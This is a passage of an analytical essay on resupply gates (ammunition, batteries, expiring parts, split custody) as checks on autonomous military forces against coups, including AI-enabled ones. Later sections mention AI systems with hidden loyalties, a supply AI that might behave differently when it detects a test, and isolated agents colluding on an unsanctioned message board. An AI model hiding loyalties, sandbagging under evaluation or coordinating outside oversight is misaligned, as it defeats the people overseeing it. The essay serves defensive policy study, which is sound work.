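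Rulers can also make the seizure take longer. If a loyal garrison or blocked roads added a day to the plotters' 13 hours, the force could have up to 32 hours of stock when the gate closed, instead of eight, and still run out in time. In Russia in 1917, distance delayed General Lavr Kornilov. He needed trains to bring his troops to Petrograd, then the capital, and the railway workers refused to run them. Luttwak considers this decisive in Kornilov's defeat. If the troops had already been in the city, the railway workers could have done little to stop them.

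### Ammunition and energy in a short seizure

If a force hardly fires, $r$ is close to zero for ammunition, and even a small stock lasts almost indefinitely. Coups usually involve little shooting. Luttwak writes that they rarely succeed if the plotters use their guns much. In Ghana in 1966, according to Time, 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah and hardly fired a shot. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* notes that the Thai coup of May 2014 used no tanks, and that in 2007 the Turkish army put pressure on its government by posting a statement on its website, which an ammunition gate could not have prevented.

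A robot on guard drains its battery even if no one resists, so an energy gate takes effect within hours or days unless civilian supplies make $v$ as large as $r$.

### Three illustrations

The forces and numbers in these examples are invented. The table gives each force's time to halt and how that time changes if the force captures one depot.

| Illustration | What runs out first | Time to halt | With one depot captured |
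|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 battery robots in a capital, without civilian power | Battery charge | 30 hours | 60 hours |
| The same robots with access to the grid | Nothing during the seizure | None from lack of energy | No change |
| 100 strike drones in continued fighting | Missiles | 3.4 days | 23 days |
| 5,000 robots holding down a country | Spare parts | 200 days | 300 days |

#### Battery robots in the capital

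Suppose plotters have 1,000 robots and need 600 on the streets at any time. Each has a 5-kilowatt-hour battery and uses 280 watts on average, standing guard most of the time and driving for 12 per cent of it. The force starts with 5,000 kilowatt-hours and uses 168 kilowatts. If the plotters rotate the robots and switch off those not on duty, the force lasts 30 hours.

A complete energy gate would be too slow to prevent a 13-hour seizure, but it would stop the robots the following day. Capturing a depot with 1,000 charged batteries would delay that by 30 hours. If the depot also had working chargers and its own power supply, the robots could keep operating indefinitely.

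Robots that can charge from the grid hardly need a depot. A force using 168 kilowatts needs 84 wall sockets supplying 2 kilowatts each, fewer than a large office building has. It uses about as much electricity a day as 400 European households. If each robot takes five minutes to plug in, three people working around the clock could connect them all.

If the government cut off the city's electricity, the plotters could use petrol generators. They would need about 2,000 litres a day, assuming each litre yields two kilowatt-hours, so a filling station holding 30,000 litres would supply them for 15 days.

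#### Strike drones with a fixed load

Suppose the plotters have 100 reusable drones with four missiles each. On the first night, they want to hit 30 targets, including the palace, the army headquarters and the nearest loyal air base, with two missiles each. That takes only 60 of their 400 missiles, so an ammunition gate that closed as the first drone took off would make no difference to the seizure.

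The gate would matter only if the government kept fewer than 60 missiles on the drones in peacetime. Sixty is enough to arm 15 drones fully. Even then, the plotters could shorten their list of targets, as the majors did in Dhaka in 1975, and three targets would take six missiles.

If loyal troops fight back, the gate begins to work. The drones have 340 missiles left and use 100 a day, so they run out of missiles after 3.4 days. Capturing a depot with 2,000 missiles would extend that to 23 days, probably long enough to win. Guarding the depot is therefore much more important here than with the battery robots, because the plotters can get electricity and fuel from civilian sources, but not guided missiles.

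#### Repression after the seizure

Suppose new rulers have 5,000 robots and need 3,000 in use to control the country. They keep the other 2,000 switched off as a reserve. If half a per cent of the robots in use break down each day, they lose 15 a day, and without repairs the reserve lasts 133 days. If mechanics can repair one in every three broken robots with parts from the other two, the net loss falls to ten a day and the reserve lasts 200 days. Seizing a depot with parts for 1,500 repairs adds 100 days.

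If most people submit, the ammunition lasts longer than the parts. With 300 rounds for each robot, the force has 1.5 million rounds, which would last about two years at 2,000 a day. A large uprising could raise use to 50,000 a day and exhaust the stock in 30 days, well before the parts ran out. Widespread resistance would therefore make the gate take effect sooner, but many people would be killed.

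Two hundred days is a long occupation, and the rulers would spend it looking for other suppliers. By then they would also control the state, so they could dismiss the custodians, take over every depot and order factories to make parts. The gate would then work only for supplies outside their control, such as imported seekers or motors. In this case, losing the government that appointed the custodians matters much more than losing one depot.

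### Stocks for a coup and stocks for a war

The stock that plotters could use in a coup is the same stock that a loyal army needs in the first hours of a surprise attack. If it takes $L$ hours to deliver more, and the army uses supplies at a rate $r_w$ in war, it needs a forward stock of at least $r_w L$. To stop a coup in which it would use them at a rate $r_c$, the stock must be smaller than $r_c(D - d)$. Both conditions can hold only if

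$$\frac{r_w}{r_c} < \frac{D - d}{L}$$

It is almost impossible to set an ammunition stock that would run out during a coup but be large enough for war. Suppose a tank would fire one shell on the day of a coup and 50 on the first day of a war. If the seizure ends eight hours after the gate closes, the tank could hold at most a third of a shell if it is to run out in time, and in war that would last less than ten minutes. In practice the ruler has to choose between empty tanks and a gate that doesn't stop a coup.

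Energy allows more of a compromise. If the robots in the first illustration spent half their time driving in a battle, each would use 850 watts, about three times as much as on guard. A stock that lasted eight hours in a coup would last more than two and a half in battle, and an army might be able to deliver fresh batteries in that time. The government could keep the robots at about a quarter of full charge in peacetime. But before a coup, plotters with 84 sockets could charge all 1,000 robots from the grid in about 22 hours. Someone would have a chance to notice only if they were watching the meters.

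Units with little ammunition on hand are highly vulnerable to surprise attack. When Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the U.S. Army had most of the ammunition for its mobile anti-aircraft guns in storage. Only four of its 31 anti-aircraft batteries got into action during the raid, which lasted about two hours. The Army had not stored the ammunition to guard against a coup, but guns kept without shells for that reason would be just as useless.

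Rulers sometimes accept this kind of loss knowingly. During the June 1967 war, Syria's leader, Salah Jadid, kept the army's two best brigades in their barracks at Homs and Damascus while Israel attacked. In Luttwak's account, the war minister, Hafez al-Assad, begged him to send them to the front. Jadid replied that the brigades might save a few square miles, but that sending them would endanger the regime. A ruler who withheld shells from the rest of his army would likewise be risking territory to protect his regime.

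#### Rationing only the units that could reach the capital

The conflict is less severe if only some units have to be kept short of supplies. In 1967, by Luttwak's estimate, only about 4,000 of Portugal's 150,000 troops could have intervened effectively in Lisbon during a coup. Most of the others were fighting in Africa, and the air force could bring back only about a thousand a day. The government could have rationed ammunition to the few battalions near Lisbon without taking any from the troops at war.

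Few countries have such a convenient arrangement. Luttwak imagines a similar plot in Germany, where the roads are good and no troops are tied down overseas, that leaves 221,000 of 450,000 troops under government control and able to intervene. Rationing every unit within reach of the capital there would mean rationing much of the army.

Long-range drones make distance even less useful as a safeguard. A drone that flies 2,000 kilometres at 200 kilometres an hour can reach the capital from almost anywhere in most countries within ten hours. The government would have to ration supplies to all such drones, including those on the frontier that it would need most in a surprise attack. Ground robots are easier to ration by distance, because they need trucks or trains to travel far, which a government can stop.

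### A few large depots or many small ones

Dividing the stores among many depots leaves less for plotters to capture at each one, but even a small depot may be enough if only a small part of the army rebels. Suppose an army of ten brigades has 60 days of supplies, and one brigade rebels. If all the supplies are in one place, the rebels can capture enough to last them 600 days. If the army divides the supplies equally among 20 depots, each still holds enough to last the rebels 30 days. The army would need 600 depots to leave them only one day's supply at each.

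More depots also give plotters more chances to seize one. If they have a 10 per cent chance of taking any particular depot, and the chances are independent, their chance of taking at least one is 27 per cent with three depots and 88 per cent with 20. The real difference could be larger, because 1,000 guards divided evenly would leave 333 at each of three depots but only 50 at each of 20. Each additional depot also has a commander who might be a friend of the plotters.

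A few large depots are therefore better for stopping a coup, as long as the government can keep them out of the plotters' hands. But if it loses one, the plotters may have enough supplies for a civil war. In a long fight, 20 small depots would limit the damage from each loss.

The argument reverses against a foreign enemy, because many small depots are harder to destroy than a few large ones. Suppose the enemy has 12 missiles, each with an even chance of destroying its target. It can fire four at each of three large depots and expect to destroy about 94 per cent of the stock. If the stock is spread across 20 small depots, it can fire at only 12 of them and expect to destroy six, or 30 per cent. In September 2024, Ukrainian drones hit a large Russian arsenal at Toropets, west of Moscow. Estonian military intelligence estimated that 30,000 tonnes of munitions exploded, enough to supply Russia's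 forces for two or three months.

Many separate bunkers inside one guarded site are a partial answer. If the bunkers are far enough apart, an explosion in one won't destroy the rest, and the guards can stay together. But plotters who defeat those guards get everything, and the longer fence is harder to watch.

#### Where to put them

The distance to a depot can delay plotters as much as its guards do. Suppose the nearest depot is 100 kilometres from the barracks, in the opposite direction from the capital. A convoy driving at 40 kilometres an hour would take two and a half hours to get there, perhaps two to load and two and a half to return. The trip would add seven hours to the plot and might reveal it before anyone reached the capital. But loyal troops would lose the same seven hours if an enemy attacked, unless the depot lay on their way to the front.

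A ruler can get some protection against a coup and still keep supplies within reach for a war by placing depots between the barracks and the frontier. Troops would pass the depots on their way to war, but would have to go the other way to collect supplies before marching on the capital. However, this puts the stores closer to the enemy, who can hit them with shorter-ranged weapons or overrun them in the first days of a war. In the summer of 2022, after Ukraine began hitting Russian depots with American HIMARS rockets, Russia moved many of its stores farther back and spread them out, so its trucks had to drive farther.

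Another possibility is to keep bulky supplies near the troops and lock up only a small part that makes them work. A heavy artillery shell weighs about 45 kilograms and its fuse about one. Ten thousand shells weigh 450 tonnes, but a single large truck could deliver their fuses. With the shells already at the guns, the delivery time $L$ would be much shorter than for complete rounds, so the army could hold fewer usable rounds in peacetime. Spreading the shells among many sites would also protect most of them from an enemy attack.

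Separate storage would suit missiles even better than shells, because missile seekers and special batteries are small, hard to make and useless for most other purposes. Plotters would need to take both stores, or find a custodian willing to hand over the missing part. But an enemy could make all the shells unusable by destroying a single fuse store, so the army would want several. Plotters who captured any one of them could then arm thousands of shells.

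## Who would hold the gate over an autonomous force

Storing fuses apart from shells protects a country only if whoever holds the fuses would refuse the person trying to seize power. Most of the rulers in the earlier cases feared their generals, so they could protect themselves by choosing the custodians. A leader planning a self-coup would also choose the custodians, and they would open the stores for him.

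Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that leaders could seize power with AI systems loyal only to them, that someone could hide loyalties in a system during its training, and that a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems. In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that an American president who wanted to stay in power illegally would get little help from soldiers, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect one another to be. Robots could replace those soldiers, and Davidson thinks current law might allow someone to program them simply to obey the commander in chief. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but calls the number "very made up".

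The report by Davidson and his colleagues recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that governments buy military AI from several providers, and that no single person direct a large army of robots. In the AXRP interview, Davidson adds that one company's AI could run a robot while another company's AI had the power to shut it down.

Their main recommendations do not include control over ammunition, energy or repair, and nobody seems to have published a proposal to use resupply as a check on an autonomous force. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, comes closest by suggesting that AI weapons not be sold to an authoritarian country at high risk of such a coup, but that would control only the first delivery, not what the weapons need afterwards. The case for a resupply gate is therefore an inference from human armies, proposals for other weapons and how long machines run.

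A gate could back up the shutdown power that Davidson describes. Shutting down a robot takes seconds, but it depends on software that a disloyal developer may have altered. Withholding batteries is slower but doesn't depend on that software. Four designs might prevent a leader from controlling the gate.

### Custody split between several bodies

A government could divide the stores among bodies that answer to different authorities, such as the defence ministry, the legislature and the regions. The rule for combining their consent matters a great deal. Suppose three custodians fail independently of one another, each with a 10 per cent chance of giving supplies to plotters and a 10 per cent chance of failing to answer a lawful request.

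| Consent needed | Plotters get supplies | Lawful request fails |
|---|---|---|
| A single custodian | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring all three custodians to approve a release would make a coup very hard to supply, but the army would go without ammunition in more than a quarter of real emergencies. Requiring any two to approve would make a coup harder to supply than relying on a single custodian, and would also leave the army without ammunition in fewer real emergencies.

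A rule that two of three bodies must cooperate can be enforced with physical parts as well as with codes. Suppose a missile needs a seeker, a special battery and a fuse. One body holds seekers and batteries, another holds batteries and fuses, and the third holds fuses and seekers. Any two bodies can then complete a missile, but none can do so alone. This requires the government to buy and store twice as many of each part.

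Many legislatures already hold a gate of this kind. The US Constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, so a president who wants to keep an army has to go back to Congress for money. But a two-year limit is far too long to stop a coup.

The bodies that share custody may not be independent in practice. In the United States, governors control the National Guard in the 50 states, so their troops could guard stores that the president doesn't control. But a president can call the Guard into federal service, which puts those troops under his command. Davidson describes leaders in self-coups filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. If the same leader appointed all three custodians, they would offer little more protection than one.

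Replacing custodians takes time, though, and people can see it happening. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, where leaders removed the checks on their power over many years. Split custody would force a leader to capture several institutions before he could count on his supplies. That would give his opponents time to respond, but it would do little once he had captured the institutions.

### Crews who can refuse

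Another design keeps people loading, charging and repairing the machines, and gives them the right to refuse. This would require little change at present, because autonomous forces already need people for that work. If robots replaced the soldiers, the supply and repair crews might be the only people whose cooperation a leader still needed.

Crews have sometimes refused to cooperate. CAPSAT, Madagascar's support corps, twice turned against a president, and South Korean officers left their ammunition in its boxes in December 2024. But those soldiers could see the crowds they might have to shoot. A mechanic changing a robot's batteries in a depot 50 kilometres away would see nothing unusual. In a self-coup, his orders would also come from his lawful superiors, so he might not realise there was anything to refuse.

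A leader also needs very few people, and he can pick them. Suppose each crew member has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is then 86 per cent in a crew of three, but only 5 per cent in a crew of 60. Automation reduces the number of people needed, so it weakens this gate even before it removes the last of them. A law could require larger crews than the work needs, but treasuries and generals would want to repeal it.

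A government could make it harder for plotters to hand-pick the crews by assigning them at random from a service outside the force's chain of command. It could also require the force to tell crews where the machines are going, and make it a crime to supply machines deployed against the legislature. These measures would help, but crew members would not really decide independently whether to refuse. If mechanics side with the likely winner, as Singh found officers do, a whole crew may go along.

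### Parts that expire

A weapon could contain a part that stops working after a set time unless someone outside the force replaces or renews it. People have proposed this mainly for portable anti-aircraft missiles, which governments sometimes give to rebels and then struggle to get back. The United States supplied Stinger missiles to Afghan fighters in the 1980s. Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015) puts the number at several hundred, and reports that the United States recovered only a few dozen by offering $100,000 or more for each.

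*Could New Technology Cut Risk of Giving Syrian Rebels Anti-Aircraft Missiles?* (Chalian, 2012) gives a higher figure of about 2,300 and mentions reports that some had batteries designed to expire. Michael Pillsbury, then a Pentagon official, had visited the factory in 1985 and asked whether the batteries could go dead after some months or years. The engineers told him they could do almost anything, but not quickly. During Syria's civil war, the military analyst Anthony Cordesman raised the idea again, suggesting missiles with batteries that would last only weeks or months and a code users would have to enter.

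Small Arms Survey describes a missile control very close to a resupply gate. A key or code would enable the missile for a limited period, after which its users would have to return it to a secure depot or have someone reset it with special equipment. The missile would have to be enabled well before an attack, because a Stinger's battery gives only 45 seconds of power once the operator starts it. An army would also need a secure system for managing the codes, reset equipment, and a way to check the identity of anyone requesting access.

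More than a decade ago, the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms exports, agreed to put launch controls into newly designed missiles as the technology became available, provided that the controls didn't make the missiles less effective for lawful users. In February 2015 Small Arms Survey knew of no portable missile with secure controls, and Fortune (2016) reported that none existed publicly. Armies do accept expiring codes on some equipment. Stinger teams carry a device that checks whether an aircraft is friendly, and headquarters has to load new codes every few days because the old ones expire. But the missile will fire without the device, so a team can still use it if the new codes arrive late.

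In 2014, the Islamic State group captured American-made tanks and other equipment from the Iraqi army at Mosul. Later that year, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* that any weapon with electronics could have an expiry date. After that date, the weapon would work only if it received a coded renewal signal from a satellite. Renewal would be routine unless, for example, someone had stolen the weapon.

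Zittrain considered three possible holders of the switch. The government that bought the weapons could use it to disable stolen tanks, but in a self-coup the leader would keep renewing the authorization for his own. He would find it harder to control the supplying government, though buyers might go elsewhere. The United Nations Security Council could hold the switch, but any permanent member could veto its use.

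#### How short the life would have to be

How quickly the force halts depends on how long the part lasts. Suppose a force has 1,000 robots and needs 600 of them, each robot needs a new part every 30 days, and the replacement dates are spread evenly. If the custodians stop issuing parts, 400 robots stop within 12 days. To stop 400 within the eight hours available in the earlier example, the part could last only 20 hours, and the custodians would have to issue 1,200 a day. They would also have to refuse early replacements, or plotters could renew every robot's part just before the coup.

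An army whose robots stop within 20 hours of losing contact with its custodians is an easy target for a foreign enemy. Zittrain worried most that an enemy might hack a kill switch and use it. A battery that runs down has no signal to hack, but the sites that issue new ones would be targets, just as fuse stores would. Giving units on the frontier parts that last longer would reduce the danger, but a 30-day part, like other slow gates, would matter only after plotters had seized power.

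Retired officers who had worked with Stingers raised a different objection. Robert Drolet, who had managed the Stinger programme, told Chalian that the consequences would be dire if the control failed. Another officer thought that anyone who got hold of a modified missile could undo the modification. That risk is greater with an autonomous force than with rebels who have a few missiles, because a leader who controls a state has engineers and as much time as he needs. Expiring parts are therefore most useful if they are hard to make and come from somewhere he doesn't control.

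### Ammunition only on a named civilian's approval

In the last design, a unit's ammunition stays locked up until a particular civilian official approves its release. The United States used a rule of this kind in its capital in January 2021, when the District of Columbia National Guard was preparing to help the police during protests against Donald Trump's defeat in the presidential election. On 4 January the acting secretary of defense, Christopher Miller, ordered in *Employment Guidance for the District of Columbia National Guard* (Miller, 2021) that the Guard's troops could not receive weapons, ammunition, batons, helmets or body armour without his "subsequent, personal authorization".

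The next morning Lubas (2021) sent out an order from the secretary of the Army, Ryan McCarthy, in *Final Signed Memo to DCNG*. McCarthy required his own approval for weapons and ammunition too, but he let soldiers keep helmets and body armour in vehicles or buildings near their posts.

Miller (2021), in *Statement of Former Acting Secretary of Defense Christopher C. Miller*, told Congress that he had limited the use of troops partly because of talk of a military coup and martial law. According to the House January 6th Select Committee's *DC National Guard Preparation for and Response to January 6th*, Trump had considered proposals to have troops seize ballot boxes, and a reporter had asked McCarthy whether the Army was planning to do so. The officials were also reacting to the protests of June 2020, when they had given orders orally and a Guard helicopter had flown low over demonstrators,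 after which McCarthy wanted written plans.

Of the historical cases, this one comes closest to a gate against a leader, because officials below the president set the limits partly out of concern about how he might use the troops. The gate was weak because the Guard in the capital answers to the president, who had only delegated his authority to the secretary of defense. Trump had dismissed Miller's predecessor in November and could have dismissed Miller. McCarthy told the House January 6th Select Committee he had expected to lose his job after saying publicly that the military had no role in deciding an election.

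#### What happened on 6 January

Nobody ordered the Guard to help overturn the election, so the gate never faced the threat that the people who set it up had feared. On 6 January a crowd of Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol while Congress was certifying the result, and the police there asked for the Guard's help. The *Report of US Army Operations on January 6 2021* (2021) counts about 154 Guard members on duty and available to respond at one o'clock, spread across at least 37 places. None had lethal weapons. Forty of them formed a quick reaction force at an air base 12 miles away.

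Miller approved a full mobilisation at three o'clock, and Guard troops began work at the Capitol at 5.22. Their commander, Major General William Walker, blamed the restrictions for part of the delay. Axios' *Former Pentagon chief blames media "hysteria" for lack of troops* (2021) reported his testimony that without them he would have sent the quick reaction force immediately. He also had to supply a plan before using the force, and told the House January 6th Select Committee that this left him with "just a reaction force".

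Miller rejected this account. He told Congress in his statement that the city's mayor had asked for unarmed help and that Walker could have met the requirement for a plan with an oral briefing lasting seconds. Official investigations have not settled the matter. The Select Committee found no evidence that anyone had delayed the Guard on purpose, according to *Guard Deployment Wasn't Intentionally Delayed on Jan. 6, House Committee Finds* (2022), and the Pentagon's inspector general had also concluded that officials did not delay or obstruct the response. In March 2026 the chairman of the House Select Subcommittee on January 6 (2026) wrote that severe restrictions had caused the delay, and asked the inspector general to look again. The restrictions could have slowed the response without anyone intending it.

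The ammunition clause probably made little difference. Troops facing a crowd armed with flagpoles and pepper spray needed shields, helmets and permission to go to the Capitol more than bullets. The need for approval to change their task seems to have delayed them. The case is therefore better evidence that requiring a named person's approval can delay troops in an emergency than that locking up ammunition can.

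Part of the confusion was whether Walker had received the approval. According to the inspector general's report, McCarthy called Walker at about 3.05 and again at about 4.35. The House Select Subcommittee on January 6 points out that Walker's testimony didn't confirm this, and that McCarthy said one of his staff had made the calls. Meanwhile Walker was on a video call and, according to CNN (2022), told his lawyer that he might send his troops anyway and take the responsibility. He didn't send them. The gate held because he chose to obey it, which a general planning a coup would not have done.

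An autonomous force could avoid some of these problems. The approver could sign a time-stamped electronic order that opens a physical lock, so nobody would have to remember a telephone call. The government could also approve shields and helmets in advance and keep only lethal supplies behind the gate. It would be harder to name an approver whom the leader can't dismiss. An officer of the legislature would be an obvious choice, but giving one this role might be unlawful in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give executive powers to an official it can remove.

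### When the supply clerks are software

All four designs depend at some point on someone refusing a request. Armies are likely to automate more of their supply decisions, because software can predict what each unit will use, check requests and send out deliveries faster than clerks can. A human clerk may hesitate when a brigade near the capital asks for a month's shells at three in the morning, even if no regulation covers it. Software will reject the request only if someone has written a rule for that case or trained the system to recognise it. Whoever controls the software's updates can also remove that safeguard from every depot at once.

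Davidson wants AI systems to follow the law. When the law is unclear, one of his suggestions in the AXRP interview is that they act as they predict the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were trying to be reasonable. He accepts that this is difficult, and that a government that automates its army will have settled in advance which side the machines support in a constitutional crisis. The same applies to supplies, because if two people both claim to be president, the software has to send the shells to one of them, to both or to neither.

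An automated supply clerk could refuse any issue above the normal peacetime amount unless two separate authorities had signed for it. It wouldn't have to judge who was the rightful president. Outsiders could test whether it followed this rule by sending thousands of false requests, which they can't do with human clerks. But plotters could build up stocks by staying just below the limit, and a system that can tell a test from a real request might refuse only in tests.

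Requiring two AI systems to agree before supplies are released gives less protection than it appears to, because one cause can make both fail. If each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly releasing supplies and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. It rises to about 5.3 per cent if each system's 10 per cent includes a 5 per cent chance of a shared failure, such as one caused by a common flaw in their training or by a government that forces both companies to remove the safeguard. Davidson thinks that companies might be in a weak position if the executive demanded AI without such limits. Systems can also coordinate when their designers meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message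 board.

For these reasons, a person rather than software should probably carry out the last step. A person with a key to a battery store can refuse a request even if both systems have approved it. But that person may get used to unlocking the store whenever the systems approve, and would then add little protection.

### Abuse by whoever holds the gate

A gate strong enough to stop a coup can also disarm the people trying to stop one, as apparently happened to Mujib's Rakkhi Bahini in 1975. Autonomous forces could make this risk worse. Davidson argues that plotters may need only about 10 per cent of a force if the rest stays inactive. Suppose 100 robots out of 1,000 secretly obey the plotters, who have hidden enough charged batteries to run them for a week. If the custodians cut off the whole force, the 900 loyal robots stop after about 30 hours while the plotters' 100 keep running. To prevent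 this, custodians would need to be able to cut off some units while supplying others, and to know which units were loyal.

The holder can also gain power without closing the gate, because everyone knows he could. The commander of Morocco's gendarmerie may have owed some of his influence to this. A company that made a part an army's robots needed every 20 hours would have more leverage. It could ask for higher prices, weaker regulation or a say in how the government used the robots, even during a war. Davidson worries that there are few checks on the heads of AI companies, and giving one of them control of the gate would remove another check.

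A government can limit the danger by letting the holder withhold supplies but not use them. A body that has only fuses can't fire a shell, and one with no combat units can't take the capital. But such a body also can't defend its stores for long against the force it is supposed to restrain.

Refusals could also have a time limit. One custodian could close the gate alone, but it would reopen at the deadline unless a court or a second custodian confirmed the decision. The limit has to be longer than the time to halt, or the refusal will have no effect. Robots that can run for 30 hours would keep running through a refusal that lapsed after 24. A 48-hour limit would stop them, but if the custodian was wrong or corrupt, it would also leave a lawful force without power for 18 hours.
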